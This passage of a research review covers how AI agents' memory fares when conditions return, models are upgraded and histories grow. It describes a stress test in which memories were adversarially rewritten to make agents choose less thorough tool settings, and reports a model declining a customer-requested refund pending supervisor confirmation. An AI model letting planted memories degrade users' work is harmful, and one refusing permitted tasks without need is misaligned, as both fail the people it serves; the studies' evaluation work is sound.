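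Almost all the results come from GPT-5, and this limitation matters most for skills. When given only the skills linked to the task, GPT-5.5 opened 82% of them and GPT-5 opened none, so a newer model might benefit or suffer more from a growing library. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without carried state. When it had the full pool of specialists instead of only the required ones, its score fell from 11.0% to 10.6% on the office tasks and from 16.9% to 15.3% on Agents' Last Exam. In the same comparison for skills, its score rose from 29.3% to 30.2% on the office tasks and stayed at 13.2% on Agents' Last Exam. Nearly all of these differences are smaller than the variation between its runs.

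## Recurring conditions: how the timing of a return can decide the result

*EvoHarnessBench* only adds to the harness, but in practice old conditions often come back. For example, a calendar company might roll back a faulty update, or an office might require a manager's approval for meetings every December and drop the rule in January. The agent has met these conditions before, so its notes may already contain the solution. To benefit, it must have kept those notes, recognise that the old condition is back, and use the old notes instead of newer ones.

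Suppose bookings need approval each December, and two assistants learn equally fast to check whether a booking is still pending. In January, one deletes its note about the rule, while the other keeps its note and labels it with when the rule applied. Both would get the same score on a test in which the rule appears only once, but the one that deleted its note would have to relearn the rule the next December.

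An agent facing a new change has no earlier notes about it to find. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the environments of command-line tasks so that a strategy that used to work would fail. The agents often came across evidence of the change but didn't work out its cause. When an old condition returns, an agent that recognises it can skip that diagnosis.

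An agent that keeps every note may still use the wrong one. In an experiment in *TEPA* (2026), after users reversed their earlier preferences, an agent that only added to its memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. The outdated preferences were on the same topic as the new requests, so a search by relevance would still rank them highly. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) treats accumulating, forgetting and recalling experience as separate abilities.

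Research on forgetting has mostly excluded tasks that return. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) points out that most test sequences show the data for each task only once, which makes forgetting easier to measure. If a task came back halfway through, a good final score on it might come from memory or from relearning.

### When a condition counts as a return

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, worked out when remembering an old condition helps. They studied models for tabular data, not language agents. Their main model, TabPFN v2, reads up to 1,000 labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new rows. A spam filter of this kind would read recent emails already marked as spam or not spam. The model's weights never change, so the stored rows serve as its memory, as notes do for the calendar assistant. Rows arrive in batches of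 100, and the model predicts each batch's labels before receiving them.

The researchers define a return by how useful old data would be. For an earlier period P and a new period Q, let

D(Q | P) = error on Q with examples from P − error on Q with examples from Q.

Period Q is a return if D(Q | P) is below a small tolerance for at least one earlier period P. This means that some old examples are almost as useful to the model as fresh ones. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses a stricter definition, which requires the data to follow exactly the same distribution as before.

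If the calendar company restores the `duration` field but adds an optional colour field, the result is a new condition under the strict definition. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, it is a return if the old notes still work. Their definition is closer to what a user cares about, but it could make the same change a return for one agent and a new condition for another, so a benchmark that compares agents should restore the old condition exactly.

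In the revisit test, Wu and colleagues used 15 artificial streams in which three or four conditions take turns, each lasting 2,000 rows. A model that reads only the latest 1,000 rows has no examples of a condition left when that condition returns. Over the first five batches after a return, its accuracy was between 0.17 and 0.51, depending on the type of stream. A version that used stored rows from the right condition had an accuracy of at least 0.99, but it was told which condition was active and when that condition began.

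The low scores come mostly from outdated rows, though, and only partly from missing ones. A third version, called reset, empties its store whenever it detects a change. It still reached 81% to 88% without any rows from the old condition, because about 200 fresh rows are enough to learn these conditions. A memory should therefore be compared with an agent that clears its notes at each change, as well as with one that keeps using outdated notes.

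### What recall is worth

Wu and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of recall over relearning. If a return lasts J batches, the average gain is

(1/J) × the sum, over batches 2 to J, of (accuracy with stored data − accuracy while relearning)

where negative differences count as zero. The formula leaves out the first batch, which both learners have to predict before any feedback arrives. It also assumes that the stored data are pure, meaning that they come only from the returning condition, and that recent feedback clearly identifies the best data to use.

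Suppose relearning costs 45 percentage points in batches 2 and 3 and nothing afterwards. If the return lasts five batches, perfect recall is worth

(45 + 45)/5 = 18 points on average.

If the returning condition lasts fifty batches, the same recall adds 90/50 = 1.8 points. The gap between an agent that has forgotten everything and one that has forgotten nothing would then be smaller than the 2.5-point variation between repeated runs of Meta-Harness in *EvoHarnessBench*. Testers should therefore report the first few batches after each return separately.

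In the experiments, the gain over reset was smaller when conditions lasted longer. On new streams with randomly placed changes, the researchers' method beat reset by 5.17 points when each condition lasted 500 rows and by 1.48 points when it lasted 2,000. The gain also depends on how hard the condition is to learn. The model needed 50 rows to learn the easiest conditions and more than 1,000 to learn the hardest. On 30 streams from standard generators, where about 200 rows are enough, the formula predicted a gain of at most 0.4 points, and the observed gain was 0.1.

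The calendar assistant can easily relearn a renamed field if the error message gives the new name. It could lose many bookings before relearning an approval step that produces no error, so the return of that step is a much better test of memory. A language agent might also recognise a returning condition from the tool's description, before any feedback, and so do better on the first batch as well.

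### How 200 rows reversed the result

Wu and colleagues' method, MICE, stores labelled rows in segments and gives most weight to whichever stored or recent rows best predicted the last labelled batch. One version closes a segment every 500 rows. The researchers tested this version on eight streams whose conditions lasted 500 or 2,000 rows, so every change fell at the end of a segment. On these streams, MICE beat reset by 3.09 points.

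The researchers then added 200 rows of the first condition to the start of each stream. The conditions and their order stayed the same, but every change now came 200 rows into a segment. MICE fell 3.67 points behind reset and did worse on seven of the eight streams. When the researchers also moved the segments by 200 rows, the gain came back, at 3.01 points.

The shift harmed MICE by mixing its stored data. In streams with 500-row periods, every segment after the first now held 200 rows from one condition and 300 from the next. With 2,000-row periods, about one segment in four was mixed. Storing old conditions would therefore have appeared helpful in a benchmark that used only the original timing and harmful in one that used only the shifted timing.

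The researchers had predicted in writing that MICE would beat reset on at least seven of the eight shifted streams, but they report that it did not. They then let MICE close segments when it detected a change, using an alarm threshold set in advance. This version beat reset on 70 of 72 new streams with random timing and on all 72 streams in a further set. However, the same three conditions follow each other in a fixed cycle in all of these streams, so the results are good evidence about unfamiliar timing but don't test unfamiliar orders.

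On 29 real data streams, where nobody knows the true conditions, the advantage is smaller. MICE beat the model with the latest 1,000 rows by 0.58 points on average, and by 4.7 points on a stream with a daily cycle. But keeping the latest 3,000 rows did better than the fixed-segment version on 21 of the 29 streams, in less than half the computing time. Before crediting an agent's memory, a tester should also compare the agent with a model that uses a longer plain history.

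Something similar could happen to a language agent, although *Recall or Relearn?* doesn't test this. Suppose the calendar assistant summarises its experience every 50 bookings. If the approval rule starts at booking 51, one summary describes direct booking and the next describes approval. If it starts at booking 71, the summary of bookings 51 to 100 covers both and may contain advice that is wrong half the time.

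### Tools that silently stop working

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested language agents on conditions that return. The idea comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a psychologist changes the sorting rule without telling the participant. In Ye's main experiment, an agent schedules meetings and has 15 tools that all find free slots. The tools are split into three groups of five, and only one group works at a time. The other groups give only a failure message, and the tools' names and descriptions don't show which group is working.

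Each run starts with group A working. After turn 15, group B takes over. After turn 40, Ye copies the saved session into three branches. In one, A returns; in another, B keeps working; and in the third, group C works for the first time. Because all three start from the same session, the branch where B keeps working serves as a matched control. After turn 65, the two branches that changed split again in the same way. Earlier groups therefore return in the sequences ABA, ABAB, ABCA and ABCB.

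Ye measures the share of slot-finding calls that go to the working group and the share of turns in which the agent completes its task. A turn can count as complete even if the agent also calls tools that fail. The table gives both shares as percentages for turns 41 to 65, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Model | A returns: calls / completed | B keeps working: calls / completed | C is new: calls / completed |
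|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 82 / 99 | 40 / 100 | 17 / 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 / 75 | 86 / 94 | 40 / 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 / 74 | 70 / 80 | 23 / 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 / 100 | 52 / 98 | 25 / 87 |

GPT-5.5's results show why a test needs both measures. It usually calls several groups, so only about half of its calls go to the working one, yet it completes nearly every task. Ye's summary score, set-shifting accuracy, is the product of these call shares across all the periods after a change. With a share of 52% in each of two periods, GPT-5.5 gets 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27. The score penalises wasted calls, which matter if calls are slow or expensive, but it is a poor measure of whether the user got a meeting.

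All four models completed more tasks when A returned than when C was new. Either recalling A or never having stopped using it could produce this result. In a small replication with another harness, DeepSeek made 81% of its calls to A at first. It made only 20% of its calls to B while B was working and 20% to C while C was working, then 89% to A when A returned. Ye concludes that the model had stuck with its first choice.

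The main experiment gives some evidence of real returns to A. Just before turn 41, ten of Gemini's 16 runs were making at least 80% of their calls to B. Even if the other six used only A afterwards, these ten would have had to make about 58% of their calls to A for the average to reach 74%. The same calculation gives at least 37% for the 12 DeepSeek runs that had settled on B. Only two MiMo runs had settled on B, so MiMo's 82% provides very little evidence about recall.

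### Would a better memory help here?

Recall helps little in this test because an agent can relearn quickly. An agent that tries one tool from each group will find the working group within three calls. Ye added an instruction to stay with the tool that worked most recently and to change groups as soon as it fails, which requires no memory of earlier periods. Averaged over the test's sequences, GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, though MiMo's and Gemini's barely changed.

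More informative errors helped less. When failed tools returned a "temporarily unavailable" error, neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek adapted noticeably better in four or five runs each. The models seem to have more trouble giving up a routine than noticing the failure.

The test also doesn't measure whether an agent can keep old knowledge, because the agents have no separate memory store and the whole session stays in the model's input. This may be why longer gaps had little effect. Group A is out of use for 25 turns in ABA and 50 in ABCA, but the share of calls to A after its return differs between the two schedules by at most 10 points for any model.

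Which group returns can matter more than when it returns. Gemini completed 74% of tasks when A returned in the sequence ABA, but 58% when B returned in ABAB. A benchmark in which only the first group returned would make an agent that keeps its first habit look more adaptable than it is.

A return may also make the next new change harder. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of tasks when C first worked after AB, but 69% when it first worked after ABA. The rate also fell from 66% to 44% for DeepSeek and from 39% to 23% for Gemini, but rose from 60% to 68% for MiMo. Perhaps the agents learned from the return to A that the answer is always A or B. But C had also been failing for 25 turns longer by then, which could explain the drops instead. The test has no ABBC branch, which would separate the two explanations.

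### Choosing the durations, gaps and orders to withhold

An agent can learn the recurrence pattern itself if the pattern is fixed. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the same documents several times in the same order. The models partly forgot each document, then began to recover it before seeing it again. This recovery disappeared when the order was shuffled. For a model with a billion parameters, the average loss (a measure of prediction error) just before training on each document was 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with the shuffled one. These models learned through weight updates, but the calendar assistant could learn a cycle by writing down that approval always follows direct booking.

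Predicting when a condition will return is useful if the real schedule is regular, as with maintenance every Sunday, but it is a different skill from recognising a return that comes without warning. Webb and colleagues list several features of a cycle that can be fixed or vary, including its total length, how long each condition lasts and when it starts. They regard only the fixed features as inherently predictable. To support a claim that an agent can recognise returns in general, a tester should withhold irregular patterns for the test.

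*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent in image recognition, a competition in which teams developed their methods on three public streams of images. The organisers then ran the five finalists' code on three new streams. Their stream generator controls when each class of image first appears and how likely it is to reappear.

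The values to withhold from the calendar assistant's practice depend on how fast it relearns and how much it can store. Suppose an assistant with cleared notes scores 45 points lower than one with the right notes during the first ten bookings after a return, and equally well afterwards. Having the right notes then raises the average score by 45 points over a return of five bookings, 22.5 points over one of twenty, and 4.5 points over one of a hundred. If practice used only returns of twenty bookings, the test should include some of five and some of a hundred. It should also vary how long the condition lasted the first time, since the assistant has little to remember from a short first occurrence.

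Tests should include gaps both shorter and longer than the assistant's limits. If its model's input contains the last 100 bookings, it will still include some from a condition that returns after 30 bookings, but the assistant will have to rely on its notes for one that returns after 500. The number of other conditions in between also matters. For example, MICE keeps at most 12 stored sets and drops the least recently used, so a thirteenth condition could push out an old one however short the gap.

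Changes should start at random points. If the assistant summarises its notes every 50 bookings, a test with changes only at bookings 50, 100 and 150 would repeat the accident in Wu and colleagues' original streams.

Switching to another fixed cycle doesn't vary the order enough, because three conditions can form only two cycles, ABCABC and ACBACB, and a developer could easily prepare for both. If any condition can follow any other, there are 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible sequences of six periods. Some of the sequences tested should return to the first condition, some to a later one, and some should introduce a new condition immediately after a return.

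The test should use conditions the assistant has already practised, so that only the timing is new. At each return, the tester can copy the assistant and run one copy with its notes, one with its notes cleared and one for which the conditions don't change. The tester also needs to check that the assistant had stopped using the old procedure before the condition came back. Otherwise, an assistant that never adapted to the approval rule in December would appear to remember the old procedure well in January.

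## New model versions: does an agent's memory survive an upgrade?

After a model upgrade, an assistant has to use notes that a different model wrote, whereas when an old condition returns, it has to find and use its own. Suppose the calendar assistant's old model saved the note "Thursdays 45 minutes, otherwise as usual". The new model may be unable to interpret "as usual", and the old model may have left out other facts that the new one needs.

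### Separating the writer from the reader

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested model upgrades by splitting an agent's memory system into parts that a company can replace separately. The writer is the model that turns the agent's history into memory, and the reader is the model that later answers questions from it. An embedding model helps search the memory by turning each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.

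They compared four memory formats:

- Raw history: the reader gets the complete transcript.
- Retrieved passages: the system cuts the transcript into chunks and gives the reader the eight that best match the question.
- Notes: the writer compresses the history into a summary of limited size.
- Fixed-schema graph: the writer fills in records of a set form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday".

The writer affects only the notes and the graph, because the other two formats keep the original wording.

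The test used 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each. Random codes replaced the names and values, so a model without the memory would score about zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models from different families, each wrote notes and a graph for every history. Each model answered questions using its own memory and the other model's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

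| Memory | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Notes by Llama | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Notes by Qwen | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Graph by Llama | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| Graph by Qwen | 84.5 | 98.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Raw history | 71.2 | 91.1 |

To measure what survives an upgrade, Goyal and Ray compare the new model's score on the old model's memory with its score on memory it wrote itself:

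retained performance = (score with inherited memory − chance) / (score with own memory − chance)

If Qwen replaces Llama and inherits its notes, retained performance is 33.9/47.2, or about 0.72, since chance is zero. If Llama replaces Qwen, it is 47.5/37.6, or about 1.26, because Llama does better with Qwen's notes than with its own. Compared with using its own notes, Qwen scores 13.28 percentage points lower with the inherited notes, and Llama scores 9.91 points higher.

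The main reason is that Qwen wrote better notes. Both readers scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and 34% to 38% with Llama's. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the facts needed for the answers, and Llama's kept 64.5%. Having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own style didn't help either, so missing facts seem to have been more of a problem than unfamiliar wording.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave the readers the note that should contain the answer, accuracy rose by only 3.6 points. Giving them the original event instead raised it by a further 46.7 points. For readers using retrieved passages, supplying the right passage raised accuracy by 36.4 points, so most of their errors came from the search.

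On the day of the upgrade from Llama to Qwen, a user would notice a drop of less than four points rather than the 13-point loss. Llama scored 37.6% with its own notes, and Qwen scored 33.9% with the same notes. With the raw history, the same upgrade raised the score from 71.2% to 91.1%. A company that kept only Llama's notes would have seen no improvement from paying for the better model.

The graph's accuracy barely changed with the model that wrote it. This result favors fixed schemas, but the test suited them unusually well because Goyal and Ray built the schema from the same event fields that generated the histories. A calendar graph with no field for approval rules would lose the December rule whichever model filled it in. In this test, the graph was also larger than the notes, and the readers searched it differently.

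### What the average hides

Averaged over the two directions, inherited notes lowered accuracy by 1.7 points but raised retained performance by 1.5 points. The signs differ because retained performance is a ratio, which divides Llama's gain by a lower score than Qwen's loss, and because the researchers calculated it for each history before averaging. Both averages are close to zero even though performance fell by 13 points in one upgrade and rose by 10 in the other, so Goyal and Ray warn against relying on the average.

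The average compares two models reading their own notes with the same two models reading each other's, so differences in writing and reading skill cancel out. It therefore measures the advantage of reading notes written by the same model, which was tiny here. But a company deciding whether to rebuild its notes needs the result for its own upgrade, where the new model reads the old model's notes.

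### A half-finished migration

Replacing the embedding model is a separate kind of upgrade. Vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable, so the company has to convert every stored passage again. Goyal and Ray moved from version 1.0 to version 1.5 of one embedding model. Both versions produce 1,024 numbers per passage, so mixing their vectors in one index causes no error message.

Converting every passage raised accuracy by 11.90 points, from 42.6% to 54.5%. Converting half of them raised it by 4.96 points. The researchers describe the difference as a loss of nearly 60% of the possible gain, but half of the passages had not been converted. If the gain grew in proportion to the number of converted passages, converting half would add 5.95 points, so mixing converted and unconverted passages may have reduced the gain by only about one point. The researchers' advice to build the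 new index separately and switch over when it is complete is still sensible.

### Repair with and without the original history

After an upgrade, a company can try to repair the inherited memory. Goyal and Ray had the new model rewrite it, and counted the repair as successful if the model then reached at least 90% of its score with memory built for it from scratch.

| Repair | Qwen inherits from Llama | Llama inherits from Qwen |
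|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes from the raw history | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Rewrite the notes without the raw history | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Convert all passages with the new embedding model | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Rebuild the graph's records | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Qwen's successful repairs from raw history cost a median of about $0.76. Without that history, Qwen couldn't restore facts that Llama had left out. Llama failed even with the raw history because every attempt reached the output limit before finishing.

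Llama's failure to repair Qwen's notes without the raw history needs another explanation. In the main test, Llama scored about 26% higher with Qwen's untouched notes than with its own, so Qwen's notes didn't need repair. Unless the baseline in the repair test was very different, rewriting made good notes worse. This is plausible because Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites in a separate experiment. A test of repairs should therefore include the option of leaving the memory unchanged.

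### The signed analysis plan

Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray saved their analysis plan in the version-control program Git and marked it with a signed tag, a digitally signed label that lets others check that nobody has altered the files since. The plan fixed four tests, the expected direction of each, the rules for excluding data and a correction for running several tests at once. It also treated each history, rather than each of its 160 questions, as one observation. An effect had to be significantly larger than five points to pass.

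| Planned claim | Estimate (points) | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes lose retained performance when the writer changes | −1.5 | No |
| A half-converted index is less accurate than a fully converted one | +7.0 | Yes |
| Notes lose more retained performance than the graph | −1.5 | No |
| Repairing notes with the raw history beats repairing them without it | +8.9 | Yes |

Both failed tests averaged the two directions. The most striking result, the 13-point loss, comes from a comparison outside the four planned tests, and without the plan the researchers could have presented it as the effect they had predicted. The loss is far too large to be chance variation between histories, but a new study should make this comparison its planned test. The index test probably passed more because half of the passages were unconverted than because of any harm from mixing.

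Goyal and Ray also recorded where they departed from their plans. They had planned to use notes only if the notes kept at least 90% of the necessary facts. No version did, so they lowered the minimum to 60%. Without this change, neither model's notes would have qualified. They also used t-tests instead of the planned bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the histories. They ran the bootstrap only after seeing the results, and it led to the same four decisions.

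The researchers call their plan an internal analysis lock, not a full preregistration. They share the plan and data on request, so outsiders can't check the tag without asking. Git takes a tag's date from the signer's computer, so the signature shows who fixed the plan but doesn't independently prove when. A public registry would supply an outside timestamp.

Correcting an analysis after seeing the outcomes can weaken a claim, even if the forecasts were publicly registered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that its team registered publicly before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released and updated before looking at the outcomes. After looking, the team found and corrected a programming error. One of their two hypotheses then passed the usual significance threshold, but the team doesn't call the result confirmatory because they had already seen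 the outcomes when they made the correction.

### Lessons for coding instead of facts

Memory that holds advice may depend less on which model wrote it than memory that holds facts. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents lessons from other coding benchmarks, such as a reminder to test a small fix before submitting it. They then swapped the lessons between models. The table shows average success rates on three benchmarks.

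| Model | No memory | Another model's lessons | Its own lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 (from DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8 (from Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (from GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (from GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

On average, models scored higher with another model's lessons than with none, and their own lessons helped at least as much. This is encouraging, but with at most 100 tasks per benchmark, differences of about a point could be noise. Some scores also fell. For example, GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified with lessons from either of the other models.

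These results also show how much retained performance depends on the baseline. GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek's lessons scored 95% of what it scored with its own (51.8/54.3), but it could already solve most of these tasks without memory. If the no-memory score replaces chance in the formula, DeepSeek's lessons retained only about a tenth of the benefit of GPT-5-mini's own. That fraction is unreliable because the full benefit was less than three points. Goyal and Ray avoid such cases by calculating retained performance only when the new model's own memory puts it at least 20 points above chance.

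### Replacing the model midway

An assistant also has to keep adding to its memory after an upgrade. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a memory made of numbers instead of text. A shared encoder turns each session into numbers, and a small gate controls how much of the old memory is kept when a new session arrives. A decoder then turns the memory into small adjustments to the answering model's weights. The encoder and gate can stay the same after an upgrade, but each new model needs its own decoder.

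The researchers replaced the model halfway through each history and kept adding sessions. They then tested the agent on 695 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences. After a switch from Qwen3-4B to the larger Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 91.4% when a gate trained for Qwen3-8B had handled the whole history. For the reverse switch, the corresponding figures were 76.0% and 86.0%.

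Both models score about 66% on the benchmark's single-domain questions without any history. Relative to that baseline, the inherited memory and gate kept roughly three-quarters of memory's benefit after a move to the larger model and half after a move to the smaller one. These shares are approximate because the no-memory scores come from a slightly different mix of questions.

Switching models midway is a weaker test than it sounds, because the encoder and the gate write all of the memory and neither changes at the switch. The final memory would be identical whether the switch came at the start or at the end. In the calendar assistant, by contrast, the new model would write its own notes and hold different conversations with users, and its notes might conflict with the old model's.

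RPMem also requires access to the new model's weights, which most commercial providers don't give. Training a decoder took from 7 hours on 8 graphics processors to 38 hours on 32, depending on the model.

### What a holdout of model versions can claim

Goyal and Ray's intervals are narrow, but they describe variation between histories, not between pairs of models. The study tested only one pair, switching in both directions, and neither model is a later version of the other. A company would typically upgrade to the next release from the same provider or to a much larger model. Such a model might get more out of sparse notes, or it might expose their gaps more clearly, and we can't tell which from these results. The histories also fitted easily into both models' input, so the study doesn't show what happens with much longer ones.

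In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to adapt memories for six commercial models, then replaced the six one by one with models that hadn't been part of the training. Their method outperformed two alternatives at every stage on one set of questions and at most stages on another. This is evidence that it works with some unfamiliar models. However, all six replacements were already available to the developers, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, is older than GPT-5.4-mini, which was in the training group.

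To hold out a truly later model, a tester has to wait for its release. Researchers have done this outside agent memory. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) includes registered forecasts that the researchers later checked against newly released models. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose waiting as a safeguard against researchers who adjust their prompts until a model gives the result they want. They registered their procedure on 25 March 2026 and ran it on the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, which came out six days later.

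Seven of the prompt setups had produced a false result with the previous model, and only one of those did with Grok. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because six of the seven came from a task in which 53 answers out of 100 were enough to count as a false result when the true figure was about 50. A fair coin would give at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. But the case for waiting doesn't depend on this result, since nobody can adjust a prompt to suit a model that doesn't exist yet.

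### A plan fixed now and run later

As with an unreleased software update, the tester can save the calendar assistant's state now and wait. For a new model, the plan should also include these steps:

1. Save the raw history and the harness along with the notes, and keep the test tasks private, so that they can't enter the new model's training data.
2. Define which model will count, precisely enough that an outsider could apply the rule. For example, it could be the provider's first general-purpose model released after the registration date and below a stated price.
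3. Fix the scoring, the number of histories, the analysis code and the largest acceptable loss.
4. Register the plan publicly, with a fingerprint of the private files that will later show that nobody has changed them.
5. When the model appears, run the test before adjusting any prompts, and report every departure from the plan.

The plan should include four runs on the same tasks.

| Model | Memory | What the score shows |
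|---|---|---|
| Old | Old notes | Performance before the upgrade |
| New | Old notes | Performance straight after it |
| New | None | What the new model can do alone |
| New | Notes it writes from the saved history | What rebuilding the notes would achieve |

The tester should do the first run immediately, because the provider may retire the old model before the new one arrives. Unlike in the GitLab upgrade, all the runs should follow the same rules for saving new notes.

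An upgrade test should also count it as a failure when a new model can't produce valid calendar calls from the old notes. Thomas and colleagues instead discard a model if more than half of its outputs are invalid and move on to the next one, which makes sense when the model is only a measuring instrument.

A quick check can't replace the full test. Goyal and Ray used 20 of their 160 questions to predict accuracy on the other 140. For a pair of models not used to calibrate the prediction, the average error was about 10 points. A check of that size could catch a disastrous upgrade but would often miss a five-point loss in accuracy.

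The wait for a new model to test may be short. Between August 2025 and May 2026, someone who registered a plan on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model from any of the four providers that Thomas and colleagues followed. Waiting for a single provider would usually take longer. Each release is only one observation about upgrades, so if an agent's memory survives two or three releases in a row, that is weak evidence that it will survive later ones.

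## Longer histories: when stored experience misleads the agent

An assistant's notes can mislead it even if nobody replaces the model. After two years in one office, the calendar assistant has more text to search than it had after two weeks. It also has more notes that are no longer true, such as the capacity of a room that has since been divided, and more records of past choices, such as a user repeatedly picking the cheapest option. All three grow together in ordinary use, so a drop in accuracy after two years doesn't show which one caused it.

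### Building histories that differ in one respect

A tester can separate the three by writing the histories instead of collecting them. For example:

| History | All notes | Outdated notes | Notes about past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| More text | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| More outdated facts | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| More past choices | 500 | 0 | 50 |

The other notes are true, and only the few that the test tasks require are relevant to them. The difference between the first two rows is the effect of extra text. The last two rows should be compared with the second, because all three have 500 notes. Each outdated or personal note should replace a neutral one of about the same length. The notes that the tasks require should stay the same and remain at the same distance from the end of the history, since a model may find recent notes more easily. The notes also need to include a correction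 for each outdated fact, or the task becomes impossible.

### Private habits in professional tool calls

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, kept the amount of text roughly constant and changed its subject. They call it "tool-drift" when a user's private preferences alter the settings an agent chooses for unrelated work. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it sets validation to `quick` instead of `comprehensive`.

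The benchmark has 105 scenarios, which combine five traits (such as impatience and thrift) with seven professional domains. Each agent makes the same tool call with no memories about the user's habits, with five or six neutral ones, and with five or six that express the trait. The neutral and biased memories match in length, format and detail. Each condition has five trials, and a fixed rule counts the settings that matter:

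degradation rate = settings worse than in the matching no-memory trial / all critical settings

In the catalogue example, validation and the search for duplicates became less thorough, but the backup setting stayed the same, so the rate was 2/3.

Each of the eight models had an average rate between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones. The difference within each model ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. This small amount of extra text did little harm by itself.

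These effects are larger than a typical user should expect. For each scenario, a language model made four attempts at rewriting the memories to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective one. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case test that doesn't estimate how often drift occurs in practice. When they moved each set of memories to another scenario for the same trait, with no wording in common, the effect fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. The lower figures are the better guide to typical use, although even these memories were written to express a single trait strongly.

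Drift also persisted with three real memory systems, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem. A simulated user mentioned the habit in a short chat, and the memory system selected what to store and retrieve. The systems often dropped the personal context, so a remark about fast eating could become a general preference for speed. But the simulated user had seen the later task and had been told to include words from the tool's settings. These systems can therefore pass on a misleading preference, but the test did not measure how often an ordinary chat would produce one.

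Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate only from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where private life and work have nothing in common. But on 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

### Replaying the full history

Outdated facts need a different test. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks that depend on a fact the user has since revised. For example, a customer agrees on a partial refund in one session, changes the amount in a later one, and then, without repeating the figure, asks the agent to pay. An automated check ensures that the agent can find the amount only in its memory.

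The full-replay control gives the model complete transcripts of all earlier sessions, so storage and search can't lose anything and any failure must have another cause. The table shows the percentage of revised-fact tasks completed, with the range across customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

| Memory | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 100 | 100 | 100 |
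| Retrieved passages | 37–70 | 45–70 | 30–95 |
| Summary, rewritten each session | 80–100 | 90–100 | 100 |
| Store of current facts | 90–93 | 90–100 | 70–100 |

The summary and the fact store replace old values, whereas retrieval returns old and new ones side by side with nothing to show which is current. In a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, the latest value was among the retrieved text in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30. (This may be slightly too low, because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.)

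The researchers also added either outdated or irrelevant records to the customer-support histories, at the same rates. When 30% of the records were outdated, an agent that combined retrieval with a fact store lost 25 percentage points. Irrelevant records had only small effects, so the drop probably came from the outdated content rather than the extra text.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the revised-refund tasks under full replay. In the transcripts, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was the customer's word. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 75% on these tasks, but for a different reason. It scored 100% under full replay and dropped to 75% when it had to rely on retrieved passages.

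Mishra and Mishra therefore recommend reading each model's scores relative to its own full-replay score. This is sensible, but a low full-replay score doesn't prove that the model is being cautious. In the pilot, GPT-4.1 mini scored 60% under full replay on customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, apparently because it failed to combine them. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong actions, and repeat the refused tasks with a verified record of the final amount. If the agent then pays, it had been doubting the source. The Opus result comes from one domain and, judging by the steps between scores, about 20 tasks.

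Full replay is also expensive. On the simplest customer-support tasks, it cost 2.7 times as much per session as using no memory. In each domain, the most economical memory added 2.7 to 3.9 times as much success per extra dollar as full replay did. These histories had only about five sessions. The cost of replay rises with every session until the history no longer fits in the model's input, so very long histories need another reference for comparison, such as giving the model only the facts it needs.

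### The same probe after a different past

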